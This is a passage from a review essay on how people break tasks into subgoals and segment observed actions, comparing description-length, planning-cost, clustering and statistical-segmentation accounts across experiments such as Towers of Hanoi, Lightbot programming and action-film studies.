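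The last column shows why a short code also means a short search. Someone who guesses all the decisions for a trip at random gets them right with probability 2^(−bits), so they need 2^bits attempts on average. Raising 2 to the average number of bits across all trips and skills gives the geometric mean number of attempts. The decomposition that gives the right behaviour the highest probability therefore has the shortest code and, in this sense, the fastest search.

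The result holds when the traveller searches by guessing a complete solution and starting again if it fails. A person who explores routes step by step might benefit from different subgoals. A geometric mean also gives little weight to a few very difficult trips.

For the Towers of Hanoi, the best decomposition has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. One of Lange and Faisal's macros crossed the boundary between these regions. Their macros came from a single solution and ignored which disk was moving, whereas Solway and colleagues compressed the solutions to every possible problem and recorded the position of every disk. Whether compression finds the sensible subgoal can thus depend on the data and the code.

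### Where people put the bus stop

In the first of four experiments, 40 participants learned the ten-location town without seeing a map. They spent at least 40 minutes picking out the three neighbours of one location after another. The researchers then told them they would be making deliveries and asked them to choose where to put a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere in town. After an adjustment for chance, their first choice was one of the two locations at the ends of the central link 4.4 times as often as it was one of the other locations.

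These two locations are also the most central. Each is on average 1.9 steps from the other nine, compared with 2.3 or 2.9 steps for any other location. Someone who had never thought of the town as two halves could therefore have chosen the same bus stop. Solway and colleagues recognised that the bus stop might have prompted a special way of thinking, and left it out of the other experiments.

The second and third experiments used a town of 19 locations in which every trip between the two sides passes through one bottleneck. These experiments tested how people plan, so participants saw a map from time to time. In the second, ten participants marked all the locations on a shortest route, in any order, and tended to mark the bottleneck first. They also tended to choose it when asked to name just one location on the route. In the third, 21 participants saw a start, a destination and one other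 location, and said whether they would pass through that location on the way. They responded faster when it was the bottleneck, whether the correct answer was yes or no. Both results suggest that people first consider whether they have to cross to the other side and work out the individual steps later.

In the fourth experiment, 35 participants solved three-disk Towers of Hanoi problems on a computer. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single region boundary and the other crossing two. Each region corresponds to a position of the largest disk, so participants chose between moving that disk once and moving it twice. Seventeen participants mostly moved it once and seven mostly moved it twice.

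These experiments are good evidence that people plan around bottlenecks, but weaker evidence of why, because a bottleneck is a sensible subgoal by almost any standard. It lies on many routes, is close to everything else, and separates groups of closely linked locations. A person might choose it for any of these reasons rather than because it gives the shortest code. Solway and colleagues don't suggest that people calculate the marginal likelihood, and they leave open how people arrive at similar subgoals.

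### Planning cost as a rival explanation

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals to make planning easier. For each trip, a planner picks the sequence of subgoals that maximises

− (length of the route) − (time spent searching for it)

The value of a set of subgoals is the average of this quantity over all trips.

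Suppose a destination is six steps away and every location offers three ways to continue. A planner would have to examine 3⁶ = 729 routes. With a subgoal halfway, it examines only 27 routes for each half, or 54 in total, so the subgoal helps even if the planner makes the trip only once. In the description-length model, by contrast, a skill has to be useful on several trips to justify the bits needed to describe it. The two theories' predictions therefore differ most clearly for subgoals that make one difficult problem easier but never recur.

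The best subgoals also depend on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues considered several methods, including these three:

- Iterative deepening examines all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on. It needs little memory but examines many routes repeatedly.
- Breadth-first search spreads outwards from the start and considers each location at most once, but has to remember where it has been.
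- A random walk moves to a random neighbour until it happens to reach the goal. A subgoal usually makes this search longer, because the walk might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

The graphs from 2014 could not distinguish between the theories. In the ten-location town, the description-length model, the planning-cost model and several others all predict the same subgoals, the two ends of the central link. To find graphs on which the theories differ, Correa and colleagues computed each theory's predictions for all 11,117 connected graphs with eight locations. They then drew 30 at random from the 1,676 that suited their experiment. Many of these have no obvious bottleneck.

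Testing the description-length model on such graphs requires an extra assumption, because the model returns regions instead of subgoals. When a trip passes from one region to the next, the subgoal could be the last location in the first region or the first location in the second. The choice hardly matters in a symmetrical town. But if a single location joins two groups, it has to belong to one of them, so its neighbours in the other group are also on the boundary. Correa and colleagues gave all boundary locations equal weight. The description-length model therefore made yes-or-no predictions, while the planning-cost model could rank every location.

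They also had to exclude trivial divisions, such as treating the whole graph as one region. They don't explain why, but skills probably save very little in such small graphs. Splitting even the ten-location town in half saves only 12 of 352 bits. The test therefore concerns the best nontrivial division, which may not give the shortest description overall.

### Eight hundred people and thirty graphs

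Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included in the analysis. Each learned one graph by making 60 trips between icons randomly arranged in a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph. During a trip, they could see only the links from their current location. Half the trips were a single step long. The researchers chose these short trips to even out the number of visits to each location. Otherwise, people might have named a location just because they had been there often.

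Participants then answered three kinds of question. For ten trips, they chose a location they would visit along the way. For the same ten trips, they were asked to choose the location they would set as a subgoal, or to click on the destination if they would set none. Finally, they chose one location for instant teleportation. The table uses a likelihood-ratio statistic to show how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did.

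| Prediction based on | Explicit subgoal question | "Along the way" question | Teleportation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Description length | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Bayesian clustering of the graph | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Visit frequency | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
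| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness centrality measures how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations. Bayesian clustering is the model of Tomov and colleagues, described below.

The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, so it can be converted into bits. If people chose at random among the seven possible answers to the explicit question, encoding each answer would take 2.81 bits. With roughly 8,060 answers, betweenness reduces this by about 0.50 bits per answer, the best planning-cost model by 0.46 and the description-length model by 0.35. The ranking is clear in a sample this large, but every theory leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

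Planning cost with iterative deepening did better than description length on all three questions. This favours the planning-cost explanation, though the yes-or-no predictions put the description-length model at a disadvantage. The result also depends on the search method, because planning cost with a random walk did worst on the explicit question. The experiment couldn't show which search method people use, since most planning is mental and can't be seen in their moves.

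Betweenness predicted people's answers even better, and it involves neither a code nor a search. Its predictions are very similar to those of the iterative-deepening model, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut. If so, a system learning from demonstrations might predict people's subgoals better by counting visits to each place than by compressing the trips. This could work if the recordings were a fair sample of shortest trips between all pairs of places, because the share of recordings that pass through a place would then be roughly its betweenness. Recordings are rarely that representative, though, and in this experiment, where the short trips had evened out the counts, visit frequency predicted people's answers less well than description length did.

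The evidence comes largely from people's own reports of their subgoals. To check these reports against behaviour, Correa and colleagues looked at trips with several equally short routes. The participant's route was consistent with the subgoal they later named in 75.4% of cases, against 70.5% expected by chance. The link is real but weak, perhaps because participants were still learning the graph during the trips and were asked about their subgoals several minutes later. The instructions also said that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they normally use any.

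### A code for the map

People might look for the simplest account of the environment itself rather than of their trips through it. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that assumes its environment has a hidden structure and infers that structure from experience. The planner groups locations into clusters, using the same prior that allows any number of skills, a Chinese restaurant process, to allow any number of clusters. Links are more probable within a cluster than between clusters. As with skill sets, the most probable clustering has the shortest two-part code, which here describes the clusters and then uses them to describe the links. Because this code compresses the map, two people with the same map would form the same clusters even if one took efficient routes and the other wandered.

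The model reproduces the results of Solway and colleagues. In a simulation of the first experiment, 65% of the bus stops chosen were at one of the two ends of the link. But the model does less well on graphs where the number of links is a poor guide to structure. When a single location joins two groups, for example, it sometimes draws the boundary elsewhere because fewer links cross there. This may be why it ranked below the description-length model in the comparison by Correa and colleagues.

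Tomov and colleagues extended the model to include the tasks a person has faced and the rewards found along the way. It assumes that tasks tend to start and end in the same cluster, and that locations in a cluster have similar rewards. In eight experiments, they tested the consequences:

- People who faced different sets of tasks formed different clusters, even when the layout of the graph did not favour any particular clustering. The clusters could help or hinder them on new tasks.
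- These effects also appeared when participants could see the whole graph, so mistaken beliefs about the layout don't explain them.
- People expected locations in the same cluster to have similar rewards, and differences in reward could create clusters that affected their routes.

The last finding is a problem for any theory in which people divide the world only to plan better. Tomov and colleagues point out that similarity in rewards should make no difference if planning is the only purpose. People seem to group places partly because the places are alike, so their decompositions may reflect regularities unrelated to the task at hand.

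Tomov and colleagues say that Solway and colleagues' 2014 model cannot explain the effects of tasks because it uses a fixed set of tasks. The published calculations did use a fixed set, consisting of all shortest trips, but Solway and colleagues state that their framework applies to any set of tasks. A version that used only the trips a participant had made might predict some of these effects.

### All the trips or only a sample

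The calculations by Solway and colleagues and by Correa and colleagues cover every possible trip and treat them all as equally common. A program that learns from demonstrations has only a sample of recorded trips, and the shortest description of that sample can have different boundaries.

In the ten-location town, splitting the town into two halves saves an average of about 0.3 bits per trip, not counting the bits needed to describe the skills. The skills take 15.8 bits, so roughly 50 of the 90 possible trips are needed to justify the boundary. A trip that stays in one half takes about 0.5 bits more than it would without the split, because the traveller has an extra option to reject at each step, so local trips alone never justify the boundary. A trip that crosses the link saves about 1 bit, so about 16 of these trips are enough.

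The demonstrator may have learned the town over many years of unrecorded errands. Suppose the demonstrator is a courier who thinks of the town as two halves, but the recordings cover only a week of deliveries in one half. The shortest description then leaves out a division that the courier uses every day. Similarly, if all the recorded trips run between the same two shops, a single skill for the entire route gives the shortest code, although the courier may still plan the route in two parts.

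### Short programs and longer routes

Routes and reported subgoals give only indirect evidence of how people organise a plan, so researchers have asked people to write their plans as programs. In *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018), 164 people without programming experience played Lightbot, a game in which a robot must switch on every light on a grid of blocks. The robot can walk, jump, turn left or right, and switch on a light. Some participants could also store sequences of instructions as subroutines and call them by name. Each subroutine corresponds to a skill, and the number of instructions in the program serves as the description length.

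In these puzzles, the shortest program does not produce the shortest route. In one puzzle, the shortest route takes 46 actions, which compress into a program of 29 instructions. A different route takes 87 actions but is so regular that 22 instructions are enough. Participants who could use subroutines tended to choose the second kind of solution, with shorter programs but longer routes than those of participants who had to list every action. The pattern also held for participants who received a fixed payment for any solution, though a short program still spared them the effort of dragging more instructions into place.

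Solway and colleagues compress descriptions of the shortest routes, but people in this experiment changed the route itself to make it easier to describe. Demonstrators who do this produce more repetitive recordings, which helps methods that look for reusable sequences. These recordings may be harder for goal models, which assume efficient routes and could account for the detour by adding an extra subgoal.

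Among participants who had no subroutines, those who were not rewarded for brevity wrote more compressible solutions on two of three puzzles than those who were. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that regular routes are easier to hold in memory while planning. If so, people would favour compressible plans even when a short program isn't possible. But the unrewarded participants also had less reason to look for the shortest route, and a route that someone finds with little effort may happen to be regular.

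### Do people want short programs or reused parts?

Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, asked whether program length is the right measure. They analysed solutions to ten Lightbot puzzles from 171 people with little or no programming experience, who were paid more for shorter programs. One puzzle has two solutions of 13 instructions each. In the first, the robot takes 18 steps, and the program uses the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" three times. In the second, the robot takes 15 steps, and the program uses a subroutine only twice. Participants wrote the first more often, which neither program length nor the number of steps would predict.

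To explain this, the researchers proposed a model in which each use of a subroutine makes its next use more probable, again following the Chinese restaurant process. They compared it with simpler models using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower values are better.

| Participants favour | Bayesian information criterion |
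|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random choice) | 43,419 |
| Short programs | 33,582 |
| Few steps | 31,769 |
| Short programs and few steps | 30,549 |
| Reused subroutines | 26,987 |
| Reused subroutines and few steps | 25,680 |

The number of steps predicted participants' programs better than program length did, even though participants earned money for short programs. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may first have found a short route and then compressed it. Sanborn and colleagues, who designed their puzzles so that the best programs had long routes, reached a different conclusion. How much people will lengthen a route to simplify a plan probably depends on how much simpler the plan becomes.

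The researchers describe the preference for reuse as going beyond minimum description length, which is true if description length means the number of instructions. But the reuse model assigns a probability to every program, so it also defines a code. With the paper's illustrative settings, a third call to the same subroutine takes 1.6 bits and a single action takes 3.3 bits, so the program with three uses is 1.7 bits shorter than the one with two. In this example, people's choices count against a code in which every instruction has the same length, but they are consistent with minimising description length under the reuse model's code.

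The example is less convincing with the settings that best fit all the participants' programs. A third call then takes about 4.7 bits and a single action about 2.5, so the model favours the program that participants wrote less often. The fitted model apparently does well partly because it assigns many bits to calls, which matches people who define few subroutines. The program-length model has no setting for how much a call adds to the length. A fairer test of reuse would include a model that has such a setting but gives no advantage to subroutines already in use. Other examples support a preference for a single subroutine with many uses. In one puzzle, the common program was longer than a rare one that produced the same actions with more subroutines and less reuse of each.

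Before fitting the models, the researchers removed subroutines that a program called only once and put their contents back into the surrounding program. This changed 461 of the 1,668 programs, or 28%. A subroutine called only once makes a program one instruction longer, so participants stood to lose money by keeping it. Some of these subroutines may have been left over from earlier attempts. Others may be parts of the plan that the participant thought of as a unit even though they never recurred, and a method that minimises program length would never find them.

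Correa and colleagues caution that a program people write on a screen may differ from the plan they would follow when acting, because the interface offers subroutines and may encourage participants to look for repetition they would otherwise ignore. But participants who wrote the more common programs finished sooner and ran fewer tests, even after the researchers controlled for program length and number of steps. This suggests that the popular decompositions were also easier to think with.

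### A library that depends on experience

In the programming experiment, participants started each puzzle with no stored subroutines. Outside the laboratory, people bring skills from earlier tasks, and what they already know determines what they can describe briefly. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, model a learner who keeps two libraries of reusable parts, one for the current sequence and one that carries over to later sequences. The learner looks for a program that minimises

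reproduction error + β × description length given the libraries

where β sets the importance of brevity. The learner can examine only a limited number of candidate programs and can revise only a few earlier choices, so it may miss the shortest one.

In one experiment, 96 people learned melodies in short segments, recalled them from memory and then continued them. A program for the notes D, E, F, G might be "go up three steps from D". A model with two libraries fitted 53 participants best, against 21 for a model with one library and 17 for a grammar that never learns new parts. Models that only repeat notes or store fixed chunks best described the other five. When people made mistakes in recall, they often replaced the melody with one that has a simpler program. They also paused longer where the model starts a new part, which is evidence about boundaries that doesn't depend on people's own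 reports.

In the model, the order of learning affects which parts a person reuses. A part learned early is easy to find and adds little to a program's description length, so later programs tend to build on it. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because Zhou and colleagues did not vary the order of the melodies while keeping their content the same, though they propose doing so in future work. In their programming paper, Correa and colleagues cite some evidence from another kind of task, a 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues in which the order of examples affected the causal rules people learned.

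If order has this effect on everyday skills, two people can have different shortest codes for identical behaviour. In the earlier example, making tea and making coffee each took eight actions, and both began with the same four for boiling water. Someone who already knows how to boil water needs to store only the two endings, which takes 16 bits at 2 bits per action, and so divides each task after the water boils. Someone who first learned to make tea as a single routine can store the whole coffee routine, which also takes 16 bits. Dividing it would save nothing, because boiling water as a separate skill and the coffee ending take 8 bits each. A program that starts with an empty library and has recordings of both drinks saves up to 8 bits by storing the shared beginning once. It would therefore tend to place a boundary after the water boils in both people's recordings, although only the first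 person divides the tasks there.

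## Do statistical regularities reveal intended units to observers?

A person watching someone else tidy a kitchen can't see the plan, but can usually tell where one action ends and the next begins. Psychologists have proposed that viewers do this partly by tracking which motions tend to follow one another. Someone who wants a drink reaches for a glass, grasps it and lifts it, so grasping is easy to predict after reaching. What the person does after putting the glass down is much harder to predict. If most intentional acts are like this, motions within an act predict one another better than motions on either side of a boundary between acts, and an observer could find the boundaries without knowing the person's goals.

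*Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action* (Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) points out that if observers can find intended units from statistical regularities, this would help explain how infants notice boundaries between intentional acts before they have a developed understanding of other minds. Finding units this way also resembles compression, because predictable motions take few bits to encode.

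### Arbitrary actions

Baldwin, Andersson and colleagues (2008), in *Segmenting dynamic human action via statistical structure*, tested whether adults can use such regularities without other clues. They arbitrarily grouped 12 short motions with objects into four "actions" of three motions each, such as stack–poke–drink and blow–touch–rattle, and joined the actions in random order into one continuous film. Poke always came after stack, and drink after poke, but several motions could come after drink.

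After watching the film, participants saw pairs of clips and said which clip in each pair was more familiar. One showed an action and the other a "part-action" that crossed a boundary between actions, such as rattle–stack–poke. Participants tended to choose the actions. *Babies Catch a Break* describes a similar ability in infants of seven to nine months, who looked longer at part-actions than at actions.

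Meyer and Baldwin (2011) point out in *Statistical learning of action* that the actions were not only more predictable than the part-actions but also more frequent. They give the example of a cook who stirs the soup, tastes it, rinses a dish, stirs, chops a vegetable, stirs, rinses again, seasons the soup and tastes it. "Stir, taste" and "season, taste" each occur once. But the cook tastes after the only seasoning and after one of the three stirrings, and seasoning and tasting are more likely to share a goal than stirring and tasting are. Byte-pair encoding, which counts pairs, would rank the two pairs equally. Pointwise mutual information, the measure Odem applied to command logs, gives 2.2 bits for "season, taste" and 0.6 for "stir, taste".

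To separate frequency from predictability, Meyer and Baldwin made two of their four actions twice as common as the other two. Some part-actions then occurred about as often as the rarer actions but were less predictable. They ran four experiments with 32 students each:

- When two actions were equally predictable, participants chose the more frequent one as more familiar 62% of the time, which is better than chance.
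- When two sequences were equally frequent, participants chose the more predictable one 58% of the time. After a longer film, the figure was 47%. Neither differs reliably from chance.
- In the last experiment, which mixed both kinds of pair, the figure for equally frequent sequences was 55%. But the 15 participants who did best on the other pairs chose the more predictable sequence 70% of the time, while the rest did so 41% of the time.

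Some people therefore seem to learn which motions predict which others, but the evidence is thin because each participant in the last experiment judged only four equally frequent pairs. Other results suggest people can learn such probabilities without noticing. In *Dissociating dynamic probability and predictability in observed actions*, viewers of continuous action sequences had little awareness of the probabilities but later rated the more likely transitions as more probable.

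### Where viewers put the boundaries

Buchsbaum and colleagues asked participants to divide a film rather than choose a familiar clip. Their 23-minute film combined 12 motions with a bottle into four actions, each of which occurred 90 times. No action followed itself, and each of the other three came next equally often. The film is so regular that storing the four actions and naming each of their 360 uses takes about 760 bits, compared with about 3,870 bits to list the 1,080 motions individually.

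In the first experiment, 43 students watched the film and then divided a ten-minute film made from the same actions by pressing a key whenever they thought one natural and meaningful unit had ended and another was beginning. On average, 50% of their boundaries were correct, compared with 33% expected by chance, and they found 43% of the true boundaries. This gives a boundary F1 of about 0.46, compared with 0.31 for someone who presses equally often at random. Only 21 of the 43 did reliably better than chance. The task was hard because each motion lasted only about a second and participants had to decide for themselves how large a unit should be.

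In an online version, 36 people divided the same film, and the researchers kept only the boundaries that unusually many of them marked. Precision rose from an average of 43% for individuals to 77% for the group, while recall stayed at 42%. Pooling removes errors people make independently but keeps those most of them share. The remaining errors were mostly missed boundaries, so the group combined neighbouring actions.

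A further experiment tested whether these units mean anything to viewers. More than 90 students each watched one of two films, then rated short clips on one of three questions: how familiar the sequence was, how well it went together, or how likely it was to make the bottle play a musical sound. Students who answered the last question knew that some actions made a sound, but had watched with the sound off. On all three questions, students rated the actions higher than the other sequences. The choice of motions can't explain this, because the actions in one film never occurred in the other, and all eight sequences received higher average ratings from students who had seen them as actions.

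This is good evidence that regularities shape what people perceive as a unit, but it also shows that regularities can mislead. The actress performed each motion separately and did not plan the order in which the researchers joined the clips, so she never intended three motions as one act. Viewers still found the regular sequences more meaningful, which shows that a sense that motions belong together does not prove anyone meant them to.

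### What effects add to frequency

Outside the laboratory, most intentional actions change something: a door opens or a light comes on. Buchsbaum and colleagues built a model that uses such effects as well as the order of motions. It adapts the unigram model of Goldwater and colleagues, with motions in place of speech sounds and actions in place of words, and adds two assumptions about effects:

1. Each new action has a small probability π of being a cause.
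2. After a causal action, an effect occurs with high probability ω. Anywhere else, including the middle of an action, an effect has only a small probability ε.

The model infers the boundaries and the causes together. With ω = 0.9 and the researchers' value of ε = 0.001, a sound takes 0.15 bits to encode after a causal action and about 10 bits anywhere else. Marking an action as a cause takes 3.3 bits if π is 0.1. A repeated effect can therefore justify a boundary even when the motions before it are no more frequent than any others.

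The next experiment tested this case. The film used only four motions, and every possible sequence of three different motions occurred about equally often. A cartoon sound followed every occurrence of one triplet, such as look–feel–poke. Over 20 to 24 occurrences, treating the triplet as a causal action saves roughly 200 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to store it. The model found the triplet at every setting the researchers tried.

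The 95 participants also found the triplet. They rated it as no more familiar than the others but far more likely to cause the sound, with an average close to 7 out of 7, compared with less than 2 for the rest. They also thought it went together better, so the effect made the sequence seem more coherent without making it seem more frequent. In *Statistical learning in social action contexts*, adults and toddlers watched two people act in turn. They learned to anticipate a pair of actions that led to a noticeable effect, but learned essentially nothing about a pair that did not.

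An effect marks the end of an action more clearly than its beginning. In a follow-up, 53 people rated how likely they would be to use sequences of one to five motions to cause the sound. They gave high ratings only to sequences that contained the whole triplet in the right order, but one or two unnecessary motions at the start did not lower the ratings. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged only whether a sequence would work, not whether it included unnecessary motions.

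In the final experiment, with 171 students, effects and regularities conflicted because a sound followed a part-action that crossed the boundary between two regular actions. Participants rated the part-action as by far the most likely cause, and as coherent as the regular actions. They also rated the regular actions as more likely causes than other silent sequences, although the regular actions never produced a sound. A model based only on transition probabilities would not have identified the part-action as a unit, and one based only on causes would not have distinguished among the silent sequences. The model that combines both cues fits the ratings better.

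A compression method could use the same information if recordings included changes in the world and the code linked them to actions. The Minecraft labels described earlier already rely on effects. But an effect does not show how the actor divided the task. Buchsbaum and colleagues give the example of turning on an oven and then putting in a cake. The cake bakes whether one person treats this as a single act or as two, and even if a different person does each step.

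### Inferring a worker's subgoals

Viewers in these experiments had no reason to ask what the actress was trying to achieve. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) gave 29 people a task that required them to ask this about workers in a simulated warehouse. The workers collect items from three rows of three and take them to one of three destinations. Each job has one or more lists of one to three items, with at most one item from each row, and a scheduler picks a list for each delivery. Workers may also pick up other items if this adds no steps to their route.

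Participants watched eight paths for each of 22 jobs, then said how many lists the job had and which items were on them. An item on a worker's path might have been on the list or just on the way. A detour to reach an item is strong evidence that the worker needed it. Without a detour, participants could judge whether the item was needed only by comparing several paths.

Much like the goal models discussed earlier, the researchers' model assumes that workers plan efficient routes through their subgoals. It also uses a Chinese restaurant process so that several deliveries can share a list. Its settings penalize new lists heavily. Introducing one for the eighth path takes about 9 bits, plus 6 to specify which of the 63 possible lists it is. The researchers compared this model with three others by correlating each model's predictions with the share of participants who chose each list.

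| Model | How it interprets the paths | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subgoals | Workers plan efficiently and reuse a few lists | 0.973 |
| Independent | Workers plan efficiently, but each path has its own explanation | 0.644 |
| Copy | Every item on a path was on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | A list is as probable as the share of paths that contain it | 0.267 |

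In one job, every path included item 5 along with other items, and workers took detours to reach it. Participants inferred a single list containing only item 5. In another job, no path included a detour, but participants still identified two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3, because those items appeared too regularly to be a coincidence. The three simpler models inferred different lists in both cases.

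The first two models differ only in whether deliveries can share a list, so the preference for a few reused lists explains the gap between 0.644 and 0.973. Here people made much the same trade-off as a method that minimises description length. However, the correlations include every possible list, and presumably hardly anyone chose most of them, which makes high correlations easier to reach for all four models.

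Participants also knew from the rules that lists existed, how long a list could be and when a worker would pick up something extra. Someone watching a stranger cook has to guess which objects matter, how efficient the cook is and whether the cook has other purposes. The experiment shows that people can infer subgoals by combining regularities with assumptions about rational action, but it supplied most of those assumptions.

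Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that learned the lists by watching the worker and then fetched one of the worker's items. After watching only a few deliveries, a helper using the shared-subgoal model did almost as well as one that knew the true lists. The simulated worker always took the best route for its list, so its subgoals were easier to infer than those of a person who takes detours by mistake.

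### A robot that looks for unlikely transitions

*Human-like Action Segmentation for Option Learning*, by Shim and Thomaz, describes a robot-teaching method inspired by the work of Baldwin and colleagues. The robot watched people handle coloured objects and recognised 17 basic actions, such as stacking a block, hanging up a shape or pressing a button. It estimated the probability that one action would follow another, and placed a boundary wherever this probability fell below a threshold. The threshold was the probability of an action's most common successor, averaged over all actions.

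For training, 18 people each spent 20 minutes performing the basic actions in any order they liked, without hearing about any larger units. Two other people then received only the names of three larger actions, "Stack", "Exchange" and "Button", and performed each twice as they imagined it. So the intended units in this test were known beforehand, at least by name, and came from the people performing them.

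The robot found all the expected boundaries in both recordings when it used the combined training data, but not when it used the data from any single person. One likely reason is that each person performed only about 210 actions on average, too few to estimate the probabilities of 289 possible pairs of actions. But from the combined data, the robot learns what people in general tend to do with these objects, which might not fit a demonstrator with an unusual plan.

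The test is small, with only two people and 12 named actions. The objects also favour some sequences. To demonstrate "Button", for example, a person removes a cover and then presses the button underneath, so the physical arrangement and the person's intention lead to the same unit, as they did in the gripper task. The robot also identified dismantling a stack as a unit, which the researchers had not asked for or expected. They judged it meaningful after seeing the result.

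In simulation, an agent that used the discovered units as options learned about three times as fast as one that used only basic actions. It also learned faster than an agent whose options led to frequently visited states. As with other skill-learning methods, faster learning doesn't show that people had these units in mind.

### Agreement with other viewers and with the actor

In everyday life, statistical regularities in action usually coincide with goals. People reach before they grasp, for example, because they want the object. When adults divide videos of ordinary activities, they tend to agree with one another, and their boundaries tend to match the apparent goals. Because the two cues coincide, such videos can't show which one viewers used. Artificial films remove the goals, which isolates the regularities but leaves no plan for viewers to recover.

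Viewers can agree on where to divide a video of someone acting even without understanding the actor's goals. Buchsbaum and colleagues cite experiments by Hard, Tversky and Lang in which adults could still divide videos of everyday actions played backwards. Whether the actions seemed intentional had little effect on where they placed the boundaries. Changes in movement remain visible in reverse and could lead many people to choose the same boundaries.

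Familiarity with an action also affects how people segment it. In a study by Sun and McDougle (2025), one group marked boundaries in videos of brief actions, such as kicking a ball, and others looked for subtle disruptions in the videos. Observers had more trouble detecting disruptions at the boundaries, especially when they could recognise the action. The effect was weaker when the videos were distorted to leave only low-level features. Observers thus rely partly on knowledge that isn't available to a compression method working from one set of recordings.

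*People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions* reports that people know which actions usually follow others. But a viewer can predict the next action correctly without knowing whether the person performing it thinks of the actions as one subtask or two.

*A Goal Bias in Action* (Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2017) used a standard closer to the actor's intention. Experts identified where goal-directed actions began and ended in an Olympic figure skating routine, which they could rewatch as often as they liked. The boundaries that adults perceived lined up with these points. Experts probably know what a skater is normally trying to do, but they are still observers. If a skater changed the plan after a poor landing, the experts might agree on the original plan and miss the change.

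High agreement between annotators shows that a label is reproducible, but the actor may have intended something else. If someone looked for butter, found none and took the milk instead, ten viewers might all see "fetch the milk", and adding ten more viewers would only make the wrong label look more reliable.

Some researchers ask the actors themselves to mark the boundaries. Defina, Zacks and Dennis had 41 people collect images of their own lives over 14 days, then review the images each night and divide the day into events. The researchers examined six characteristics of these events, including location, mood and purposeful actions. The participants knew what they had been trying to do, but they marked the boundaries hours later, with the images in front of them. The events of a day are also probably much longer than subtasks such as fetching the milk. For a demonstration, an experimenter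 could compare a plan the actor wrote beforehand with the boundaries chosen by strangers and by a compression method.
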